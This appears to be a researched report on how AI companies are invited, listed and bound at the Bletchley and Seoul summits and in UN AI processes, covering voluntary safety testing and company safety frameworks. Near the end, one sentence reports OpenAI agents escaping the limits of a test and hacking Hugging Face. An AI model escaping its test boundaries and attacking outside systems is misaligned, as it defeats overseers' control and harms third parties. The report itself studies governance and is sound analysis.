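# The formal standing of AI companies at international AI summits and in United Nations AI processes

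## What does it mean for a company to have formal standing in an international forum?

Since 2023, governments have met roughly once a year at summits on artificial intelligence (AI), first at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Over the same period, the United Nations has set up an advisory body, a scientific panel and a recurring global meeting on AI. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build most of the frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) that governments want to discuss. These companies have taken part in nearly all of the meetings, but no treaty or shared rulebook defines their standing. The government hosting each summit has so far decided whom to invite and what to discuss.

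A participant's formal standing in a forum is the set of rights and duties it has under the forum's rules or documents. These rights can include attending, speaking, signing and voting. Influence is the effect a participant has on what gets decided, and a company can gain it through money, expertise or good contacts in a ministry even if it has no formal standing.

### The legal starting point

Companies, unlike states, normally do not make treaties or vote in international organisations. Article 4 of the United Nations Charter opens membership to "peace-loving states", and Article 18 gives each member one vote in the General Assembly. The Charter comes closest to including private participants in Article 71, which allows the Economic and Social Council to arrange to consult non-governmental organisations. Business associations have participated this way, but single firms as a rule cannot,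 and consultation does not include a vote.

The Vienna Convention, which sets the rules for concluding treaties, covers only written agreements between states, according to the Asian Development Bank's summary, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*.

The International Court of Justice held that a company's agreement with a government was not also a treaty, according to the Court's summary of its judgment, *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case (Preliminary Objection)* (1952). Iran had made the concession agreement with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, a British firm, in 1933 after mediation by the League of Nations. After Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, Britain went to the Court, arguing that the agreement was both a contract with the company and a treaty between the two governments. The Court disagreed because Britain was not a party to the contract and the contract regulated nothing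 between the two governments. The League's help in negotiating it made no difference. By nine votes to five, the judges declared that they had no jurisdiction. On the same reasoning, a promise that an AI company makes to a government at a summit does not become a treaty just because other governments helped to arrange it.

Britain brought that case because only states can be parties before the Court. A company with a grievance abroad usually depends on its home state, the country where it has its headquarters and whose law chiefly governs it. Exceptions exist where states have agreed to them. For example, many investment treaties let foreign firms bring claims against governments before arbitrators.

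The law professor Daugirdas argues more generally, in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, that private actors take part in global governance when states let them in, and that states can change their minds. Daugirdas cites an estimate that the share of international organisations offering private actors some form of access rose from 56 percent in 1990 to more than 90 percent two decades later. That estimate covers charities and foundations as well as corporations, and "some form of access" can mean very little, so it is a poor guide to what firms have gained. On AI in particular, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) found that states keep the decisive voice in setting agendas, negotiating texts and carrying them out, even where many others attend.

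### From guest to voting member

Between staying outside and casting a vote there are a number of positions that a company can occupy. From the weakest to the strongest, they are:

1. *Invited guest.* The company may enter and listen. Many industry delegates at the 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague attended events held around the governments' own session.
2. *Speaker.* The company also has a slot on the programme. On the website of the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, speakers register separately from attendees.
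3. *Participant in a closed session.* The company sits with ministers or heads of government away from the public programme, as selected company heads do in a summit's leaders' session.
4. *Named participant in a chair's statement.* The official account of a session lists the company, as the British chair's statement on safety testing did at Bletchley Park in 2023.
5. *Signatory of a separate pledge.* The company makes promises of its own in a text that stands beside the governments' declaration, as at Seoul in 2024.
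6. *Employer of an adviser.* Someone on the company's payroll sits on an expert body in a personal capacity, meaning as an individual and not as the employer's representative. Google was in this position when its executive James Manyika co-chaired the UN's first advisory body on AI.
7. *Observer.* The company has a standing right to attend and usually to speak, without a vote. Companies observed the UN negotiations on a cybercrime treaty on these terms, though only for that one process.
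8. *Member without a vote.* The company belongs to the organisation and works in its groups while states take the final decisions, as sector members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, do.
9. *Voting member.* The company, or someone acting for business, takes part in the decision itself. Employers' delegates vote at the International Labour Organization, although they represent employers in general and no firm in particular.

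The ranking goes by how close each position comes to the forum's decisions. Ranking by duties would give a different order, because a signatory has made promises that an observer has not. The sixth rung, the adviser, fits the ranking least well. The adviser's employer has no seat and no obligation, and it has no say in the advice if the adviser keeps to the terms. This rung is above the pledge only because the adviser helps to write the body's own report.

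The AI summits have no formal membership, so the top three rungs do not exist there. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed adding one of them, observer status, for leading AI companies if membership is limited to countries.

### Standing without influence, and influence without standing

The cybercrime negotiations are an example of the first. More than 200 civil society groups, academics and companies obtained accreditation, the approval an organisation needs to attend a UN meeting. They had observer status and, according to Global Partners Digital's *Opening Multilateralism* (2025), limited opportunity to shape the substance. Global Partners Digital campaigns for more open processes, so this is an interested party's assessment. Still, observer status does not oblige governments to adopt an observer's wording.

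Conversely, a company that never applies for accreditation has no standing of its own in the forum, but it can still get an argument into a state's negotiating position by talking to its own government. In Britain, a standing group brings industry and civil society together to inform the government's positions at the ITU and in UN internet talks, and its members regularly travel as part of the British delegation. If the government adopted a company's argument, other delegations would hear it as a British proposal.

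Money can also bring influence without a vote. By 2012 the Gates Foundation, a charity rather than a company, was the second-largest contributor to the World Health Organization after the United States. It had no vote there, but Daugirdas notes that it chose the projects for nearly all of the money it gave. States later adopted a framework to regulate the organisation's dealings with private actors, and developing countries led the push for it.

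A company's formal standing is easier to show than its influence, because standing is recorded in rules, lists and signatures. Researchers have to infer influence by comparing what a company wanted with what governments agreed, and a match may only mean that they wanted the same thing. Daugirdas similarly cautions that the presence of private actors in general is easier to demonstrate than their impact.

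### Multilateral, multistakeholder and "in their respective roles"

In a multilateral forum, states run the process, and only they negotiate and decide. A multistakeholder forum is open to companies, civil society, academics and technical experts as well as states. Their roles vary from forum to forum, so the term "multistakeholder" does not specify what a company may do there.

The two arrangements often occur in sequence within one process. According to Natorski, governments in AI diplomacy commonly consult widely at the start and then negotiate the text among themselves. When the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, drafted its convention on AI, companies and civil society groups contributed to the preparatory work. The states excluded observers from the most sensitive stage at the request of the United States, which did not want national positions disclosed.

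UN texts usually handle the question with the phrase "in their respective roles", which comes from internet policy. The *Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), better known as the Tunis Agenda, was produced by the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit on digital technology. Its paragraph 34 uses the phrase in defining internet governance as the development of shared principles, rules and decision-making procedures by governments, the private sector and civil society. Paragraph 35 narrows this definition, which could otherwise mean that companies and governments write the rules jointly. It calls policy authority over public issues "the sovereign right of States" and gives the private sector an important role in the technical and economic fields.

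Other paragraphs support both sides of the unresolved question, which Access Now, a digital rights group, framed as one of shared decision-making or consultation. Under paragraph 68, governments develop public policy "in consultation with all stakeholders", whereas paragraph 52 urges international organisations to give all stakeholders the opportunity to participate in "policy decision-making".

In 2013, a statement submitted to an ITU policy forum called the division of roles in paragraph 35 "counterproductive", saying it diminished some participants in what should be a dialogue among equals. A year later NETmundial, a conference in Brazil, agreed that stakeholders' roles should be interpreted flexibly, depending on the issue. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, celebrated this as a repudiation of Tunis that gave non-state actors "rough parity" with states. A reader replied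 beneath the article that an informal meeting could not override a formal declaration by heads of state, and asked whether anyone really wanted private companies to have a veto on every issue. The reader cited net neutrality, the rule that networks must treat internet traffic equally, which parliaments had enacted despite opposition from some companies.

The Internet Democracy Project's *Moving multistakeholderism forward* (2014) takes a middle position. It argues that full engagement by everyone is crucial early on, while agendas and procedures are still open, and that equal footing may at times stop mattering in the later stages of a negotiation. This position is attractive, but someone has to decide when the early stage is over, and in most forums a government makes that decision.

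The reader had the stronger legal argument, and later UN texts have kept the older wording. In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement that covers AI, UN members promised to cooperate with stakeholders according to "their respective roles and responsibilities". Negotiators at the United Nations (2025) repeated the phrase in their 13 December draft for the twenty-year review of the Tunis commitments. The draft also took note of guidelines from a second NETmundial meeting. The ITU records that states adopted the review's outcome by consensus four days later. A company can cite the phrase to claim a place in the discussion, but the phrase gives it no vote, and whatever else it grants depends on each forum's rules.

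### What the documents are, and whom they bind

Four kinds of document recur at these meetings. They can look much alike in a press release.

A *declaration* is a text that states and international organisations endorse at a summit. The host usually leads the drafting, and governments negotiate the wording. It is not legally binding, but governments that endorse it can expect others to remind them of what it says. Natorski notes that only governments' representatives endorsed the final declarations of the AI summits, so a company did not endorse a declaration by attending.

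The host issues a *chair's statement* on its own authority to summarize a discussion. Participants do not sign it, and it binds nobody. A list of names at the end is evidence of who took part and, at most, of who raised no public objection to the summary.

*Voluntary commitments* are promises that companies agree to and a government publishes. This is the only one of the four documents in which companies are principals, meaning the parties making the commitment. The promises are not legally binding, but they can have effects after the summit. Velasco and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google DeepMind, credit the summit commitments with giving the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI a platform to build on.

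After some UN meetings, the chairs write a *co-chairs' summary* instead of a text negotiated by states. Governments do not endorse it line by line, and it commits no one to any action. A company's proposal may appear in the summary even if no state has accepted it.

The UN's two newest AI bodies are based on a General Assembly resolution, which only states adopt. A binding treaty on AI would normally apply to companies through national laws passed by the states that joined it.

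### The venues

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Member states had agreed to establish both a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The Panel's forty experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, according to Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*. The Dialogue is a meeting with no permanent members. Technology companies were among the participants when it first opened, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Its second session is due in New York in May 2027, 王 and 陈 (2026) report in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*.

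| Venue | Date | Host or mandate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | November 2023 | Host: United Kingdom |
| AI Seoul Summit | May 2024 | Hosts: South Korea and the United Kingdom |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | February 2025 | Host: France, with India as co-chair |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | Host: India |
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | October 2023 to September 2024 | Advise the Secretary-General on international governance of AI |
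| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Created August 2025 | Assess evidence on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Created August 2025; first session July 2026, Geneva | Give governments and stakeholders a place to discuss AI governance |

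## How were companies invited and seated at Bletchley Park in 2023?

The British government held the first of the AI summits at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In May of that year, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he invited all three to the summit, which the government did not announce until June, and got each of them to agree to let the government test new models before release.

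### The guest list

The UK government planned for about 100 participants to keep the discussion small and focused, according to its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Other interested people could attend four preparatory events, which the government organised with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, a trade association.

Matt Clifford, a technology investor whom Sunak had appointed as one of two representatives for the summit, said that company places would go to those "building the most powerful models", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'*. He denied that this was an attempt to shield the largest developers from new competitors, and said the aim was to make sure that companies building potentially dangerous systems faced proper scrutiny.

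About 150 people attended the summit, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The day before it opened, officials updated their list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The list has 46 entries for academia and civil society, 40 for industry and related organisations, 27 for governments (excluding the United Kingdom) and seven for multilateral organisations. The entries are institutions, so the list does not show how many people each one sent.

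Half of the 40 industry organisations had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*. UKTN counted 34 technology companies among the 40: 18 large or established companies and 16 start-ups or growing firms. The other six included trade bodies.

Clifford's rule fits the companies that met Sunak and other leaders on the second day, but it does not describe this much longer list well. Sony, Palantir, the German defence start-up Helsing and the security consultancy Trail of Bits all had places, and none of them was known for building the most powerful models.

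Some of the classifications are also odd. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi that had released its own large language models, appears under academia and civil society. So do Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016, and Cohere for AI, the research arm of the Canadian developer Cohere, although Cohere itself appears under industry. Officials put Apollo Research and EleutherAI, two small research groups, among the companies. Google and Google DeepMind have separate entries. The figure of 40 is therefore a fair guide to the size of the industry contingent, but not an exact count of firms.

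### The safety policies

In September, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit. They did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas the request covered, including testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring misuse and protecting model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. Another area was "responsible capability scaling", under which a company decides in advance which risks it will monitor and how dangerous a model must be before the company slows or pauses its work.

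The government's page links to policies from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The press release names all of them except Inflection. On the same day, the government published suggested practices for such policies. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, in *AI Safety Policies*, counted 42 practices and concluded after a rapid review that the leading companies were not meeting them. The government described the practices as a point of reference and did not require anyone to adopt them.

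The guest list suggests that companies did not have to publish a policy to be invited. The French developer Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI do not appear on the government's page of policies, but both sat with the leaders on the second day. Some thirty other industry organisations also attended without appearing on that page. None of the government's published documents makes an invitation conditional on a policy.

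The request seems more like a privilege, because the seven companies could describe their own practices before anyone else assessed them, and one of the summit's roundtables then discussed such policies. But publication also gave critics something to measure the companies against. Participants at the roundtable concluded that the policies needed to develop further within months and could not replace government standards and regulation.

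### The first day

On 1 November, companies sat at the same tables as ministers, academics and civil society groups. The official programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), had eight roundtables in two rounds. The first round covered the risks of misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control, and harm from the spread of AI through society. The second covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should each do.

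No company employee chaired a table. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists the chairs as ministers from Canada, Singapore and the United Kingdom, the British government's chief scientific adviser, and four people from research or civil society organisations, including the head of Partnership on AI. The British government published a short summary of each discussion after going over the points with the chair. The summaries do not attribute remarks to individual participants, so readers cannot tell from them what any company argued.

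Organisers kept the press out of the roundtables, but some participants described them afterwards. The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, told reporters that companies had presented their safety policies and admitted that they did not know exactly what their products were doing. She compared this to schoolchildren marking their own homework, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*, and left convinced that governments needed to regulate as fast as they could. This is one minister's account, but it fits Clifford's remark that the companies had faced some "tough questions".

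### The leaders' session

The second day had its own invitation list, which Clifford explained to members of Parliament a week later in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). The organisers started with the seven companies that had agreed to voluntary safety commitments with the White House earlier that year, and whose policies the British government published. The selection made in Washington therefore did much to determine which companies sat with the leaders at the summit. The organisers then added Mistral, which had raised a lot of capital and could speak for open-source development, in which a company releases its model for anyone to use and modify. They also added xAI, for which Clifford gave no reason beyond a joke about its "little-known" chief executive.

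The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) reported that Sunak planned two sessions. The first was for a small group of governments and international bodies, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. The second would add companies, academics and civil society to discuss state-backed testing of AI models.

The official record of the testing discussion is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement. It lists leaders from ten countries and the European Union: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also lists "industry leaders" of ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Clifford spoke of nine developers because he counted Google and Google DeepMind as one.

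China took part in the first day but is absent from the statement. On the second day its minister joined a parallel meeting of ministers under Donelan, open to all 28 countries. Clifford told the committee that the organisers had always intended the testing session for "like-minded" countries and that there had been no disagreement with Beijing. Clifford argued that safety testing would be intrusive and suited governments that already cooperated on security. Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad and Western ones did not serve customers in China, so the two groups worked in separate jurisdictions. Alibaba and Tencent were on the general guest list, but neither appears in the testing statement.

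The arrangement gave some companies a closer role in the testing discussion than most states at the summit had. The list of participants includes Mistral, a firm founded in 2023, but not India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria or the Netherlands. Civil society representatives were also present on 2 November, according to the Chair's Summary, but the testing statement lists only governments and companies.

### Three texts and their verbs

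The parties to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) were 28 countries and the European Union; no companies were. The parties "affirm" various principles and "resolve" to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI. They assign developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including through testing, but only "encourage" all relevant actors to be transparent about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities. New Zealand, which was on the guest list but not among the original parties, joined the Declaration in October 2024.

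In the testing statement, by contrast, governments and companies are the joint subject of the opening sentence. Together they "have recognised the importance" of collaborating to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. They also jointly acknowledge several points, including their different roles. Developers "have responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing" and to deal with the problems they find. Governments are responsible for the overall framework and recognise their growing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place.

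The statement mostly describes future action by governments, which "plan" to invest in their own testing capacity and "will plan" to collaborate and to share results where they safely can. The nearest equivalent for companies is an ambition, shared by all participants, to put the session's outcomes into practice. The tests "should" happen before and after a model's release, but no company undertakes in the statement to hand over a model. The words "agree" and "commit" do not appear in the statement, and it has no signatures.

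The firmest language about companies is in the Chair's Summary. It records that participating countries "committed", depending on their circumstances, to develop state-led evaluation, and that the companies "agreed that they would support" appropriate independent testing of the next version of their models. In the same document, the British government welcomed companies' "commitments" to allow testing before release.

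| Text | Whose text it is | What governments do | What companies do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | "Affirm" principles and "resolve" to cooperate | Nothing in their own name; governments assign developers a strong responsibility for safety |
| Statement on safety testing | The UK, as chair | "Recognise" a growing role in outside evaluation; "plan" to invest and collaborate | With governments, "recognise" the importance of joint testing; "have responsibility" to test their own models |
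| Chair's Summary | The UK, as chair | "Committed" to developing state-led evaluation | "Agreed" to support independent testing of their next models |

Much of the later confusion began when people overstated what these texts say. The government told the UK Parliament that there was a "joint agreement" for testing before and after release. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* said the companies had "signed on". When the committee's chair asked Clifford whether the developers had signed up to give access to their models, he replied that all nine had. He also pointed another MP to the second day's statement for the companies' agreement to provide access, but that statement contains no such clause.

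Clifford told the committee that the arrangement was a non-binding agreement that companies had entered in good faith, and that in theory they could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". A chair's statement had named the companies as participants, which gave them recognition but very few obligations.

### The complaints and the organisers' answers

The guest list included Darktrace, a publicly listed cybersecurity company, and several firms much smaller than Google or Microsoft. Executives of medium-sized, publicly listed technology companies were therefore not quite right when they told Axios that they could not take part because invitations were reserved for companies with the largest models. But they had reason to be frustrated, since the organisers had announced a strict rule and then admitted companies that did not meet it, without publishing any other criterion.

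Clifford told the committee that a seat at the summit brought extra scrutiny, which he said companies building something unusually powerful should face. He also argued that smaller firms would benefit if large developers had to make their models safe before anyone built products on them. He therefore rejected the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to regulate it. His argument is reasonable when applied to testing, but it does less to explain the whole guest list, because many of the companies invited were not asked to undergo testing, and companies under scrutiny also get to put their case to the people scrutinising them.

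Trade unions and civil society organisations complained that the organisers had excluded workers, let large technology companies dominate and focused on speculative future dangers. Van Huffelen was satisfied that the debates had been intense, but she also wanted unions and ordinary people at later summits. Axios reported that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute was one of three civil society representatives at the summit table. Kak welcomed the testing plans but warned that the process risked entrenching a handful of private companies.

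Emran Mian, the senior civil servant who appeared with Clifford before the committee, replied that reporters had "massively oversold" the divide between groups worried about present harms and companies worried about future ones. The published list partly supports him. It includes the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work on present harms, and has more entries from academia and civil society than from industry. But it includes no trade union, and the balance changed on the second day, when ten companies sat with the leaders.

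The organisers' ties to the industry came up again in September 2026, when Chi Onwurah, who by then chaired the committee, wrote to the government about Clifford's appointment to a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), concerned his wish to keep chairing a public research agency at the same time. The appointment came almost three years after the summit and is no evidence that Anthropic received favours in 2023, but it does show how easily someone can move from choosing the companies to working for one.

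### What became of the testing

Around the time of the summit, Sunak announced a new AI Safety Institute, which would test the companies' models. Its access to the models depended on separate agreements with individual developers. When Clifford gave evidence, officials were still negotiating these agreements with three companies, and he described them as very complex because of commercial secrets and security.

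He also told MPs that the government was not asking "at this stage" for model weights, since testers needed only the kind of access the public would have. TIME later reported that officials had asked for the weights earlier in 2023. The companies would not consider it, and the government, which had no legal power to insist, dropped the request. The institute agreed to test on the companies' own computers, and in return they promised to keep no logs of its tests. According to TIME, officials preferred to keep the companies friendly rather than risk losing access altogether.

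In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies it had looked at had not given the institute access to their models before release. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the article, only Google DeepMind had shared a model in advance, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public, without allowing time for British testing. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". The institute has often kept private both its results and whether companies acted on them, citing security and intellectual property.

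MPs treated the reported refusals as a breach. In a report the following month, the committee asked the next government to identify developers that had denied access, which Rowe's *MPs on AI* described as "in contravention of the agreement" at the summit. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, said that under the agreement, developers would submit new models to the institute. The Chair's Summary from the summit partly supports this reading, but the testing statement does not, and a company accused of a breach could have replied that it had signed nothing. That same month, the organisers of the Seoul summit planned to ask a few participants how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

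Access improved later in 2024. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, according to TIME, at least three of them before their public launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. So two of the companies in the Politico report had since given the institute pre-release access, but the other 13 models were not known to have been tested before release.

The government then renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute and kept the arrangement voluntary. In July 2025 the minister Clark (2025, *Artificial Intelligence*) answered a question about compulsory testing by promising AI legislation. Narayan (2025, *Artificial Intelligence*) reported that the institute was still working "in voluntary collaboration" with developers that October and had tested more than 30 models. An MP later asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same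 early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. In reply, Narayan (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) refused to give a "running commentary" on which models the institute could test. Outsiders therefore have no complete record to check whether each of the ten companies did what the Chair's Summary describes.

When companies do cooperate, the access can be valuable. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and it published findings within six days. But the institute had no regulatory power, and companies did not tell its researchers how they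 had trained their leading models.

By September 2026 the committee was asking the government, in a letter from Onwurah, whether it still thought the companies' voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering new legal requirements. The letter followed an incident in July in which OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

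## What changed when companies became signatories at Seoul in 2024?

At Bletchley Park, the British government issued a statement that named companies. Six months later, on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which only the companies made promises. South Korea and the United Kingdom announced the commitments on the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which they co-hosted, mostly by video, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024).

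The companies took on duties at Seoul, but agreeing to the text did not give them a seat at the next summit, a vote or a right to be consulted. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* reports that Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, looked forward to discussing the company's safety framework at the summit in France. Nothing in the commitments entitled Inflection to attend.

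### What the companies promised

The policy database AGORA reproduces the full text of the commitments in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies undertake to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to show how they have done so by publishing safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. In its framework, each company explains how it will recognise severe risks in its models and what it will do about them. Eight numbered paragraphs follow, grouped under three outcomes: effective risk management, accountability, and transparency towards outsiders, including governments.

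Most of the commitments concern managing risk. Each company promises to assess its models throughout their life, including before deployment. It will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards, and monitor how close each model comes to them. It will also explain which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches them. The company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard is good enough.

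| Promise | Wording that qualifies it |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit | The framework covers "severe risks" only |
| Outcome 1: identify, assess and manage risks (paragraphs I to V) | Companies assess risks during training, and consider outside evaluations, "as appropriate" |
| Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay too high (paragraph IV) | Applies "in the extreme", and the company sets the thresholds |
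| Outcome 2: be accountable (paragraph VI) | Accountability runs through the company's internal governance |
| Outcome 3: be transparent (paragraphs VII and VIII) | Companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial details |

Each company sets its own thresholds for the risk at which it has promised to stop. Its home government and other trusted outsiders "should" contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate", and the thresholds "should" fit international agreements that the home government has joined, but nobody has to approve them. The company also judges whether the remaining risk is below its thresholds. The commitments limit this freedom a little, since it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold, but this has been difficult in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*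 (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria and found their commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether companies had kept them.

Companies may also change their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to the three outcomes, provided that they announce the change and give reasons. Since the promise to stop is in paragraph IV, a company could plausibly argue that this clause lets it revise even that promise, and that only the general outcomes are fixed. A critic could answer that the clause was meant to allow better methods as the science develops, and the opening reference to "the evolving state of the science" supports that reading.

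By 2026, the disagreement applied to actual policy changes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approached a danger threshold, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and its graders largely share its concerns. But the revisions are public. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, from February 2026, and four later versions. Such changes may break the Seoul commitments or merely use the clause on evolving approaches, depending on who interprets the text, and the companies and governments appointed no one to interpret it.

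A company can also argue that a weaker model falls outside the commitments, because their definition of frontier AI covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2025 when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. It said the model was "not a frontier model" because others in its range were more capable, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

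### Who wrote the text, and who keeps the list

Accounts of the drafting differ. The British press release says the two governments "secured" the commitments. In the same release, the Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, says companies established them "in collaboration with" both governments. AGORA classifies the document as proposed by a private-sector company. None of these sources identifies who drafted the text or which clauses changed during the negotiations.

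The central idea came from outside government. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the concept of a safety framework in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), and a first company tried it out that September. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports that the Seoul text drew on the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's head of global affairs, presented the commitments on the day as a way to spread practices like her company's. These three companies were mostly agreeing in public to continue something they had begun, while many of the other signatories had to write a framework from scratch in nine months.

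Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Samsung Electronics came from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu AI from China. The signatories included every developer from the Bletchley leaders' session, plus seven additions that gave the list a much wider spread. The Technology Innovation Institute, which British officials had listed under academia for Bletchley, now counted as a technology company.

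"Signatory" slightly overstates the companies' position. The commitments open with the two governments' announcement that the organisations "have agreed". The organisations are later called "undersigned", but the published text carries no signatures or names of executives. The British government nevertheless wrote the next day, in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, that sixteen companies had "signed", and that description remained in use.

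The British government publishes the list of signatories on its website, in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, officials added NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. The page's history records only that "additional organisations" had agreed, and it shows no later change. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, noticed the update and asked the technology ministry about it but received no reply. The additions raised the number of Chinese companies from one to three. They also brought in NVIDIA, which mainly designs the chips that others use to train their models.

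A company can join, but the commitments do not specify how to apply, what an applicant must show or who decides. They also include no procedure for leaving, complaining about a signatory or removing one. A company could presumably withdraw by saying so and asking the British government to edit the page. The two governments assigned no official to check whether companies kept their promises.

No company has been removed from the list for missing the deadline. In February 2025 the campaign group The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the original sixteen had not met every part of the promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had no published framework by that November. METR also counted eight a month later, and its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names them as 01.AI, Inflection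 AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, IBM and Samsung, though IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu (by then called Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026. It did not rate the other six, so METR's count of twelve published frameworks among the twenty signatories remains the most recent full one.

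### The governments' own texts

The governments at Seoul negotiated separate documents, and companies are not parties to any of them. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union issued the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024) on the same day as the companies' commitments. The British chair had listed these same eleven participants together with the companies in the Bletchley testing statement.

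The leaders recognise the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI and, "in this regard, note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments". "Note" is about the weakest verb in diplomatic drafting, because it acknowledges that a document exists without approving its contents. Elsewhere in the declaration, the leaders use the warmer "welcome" for their own statement on cooperation in safety science. Lee said in the British press release that "we warmly welcome" the commitments, but the other governments had not agreed to those words.

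The following day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union adopted a longer statement, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which does not name the commitments. The ministers acknowledge the importance of "constructive dialogue with developers" and reaffirm "the particular responsibility of developers for the safety of these systems". They also plan to work with the private sector, civil society and academia to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe.

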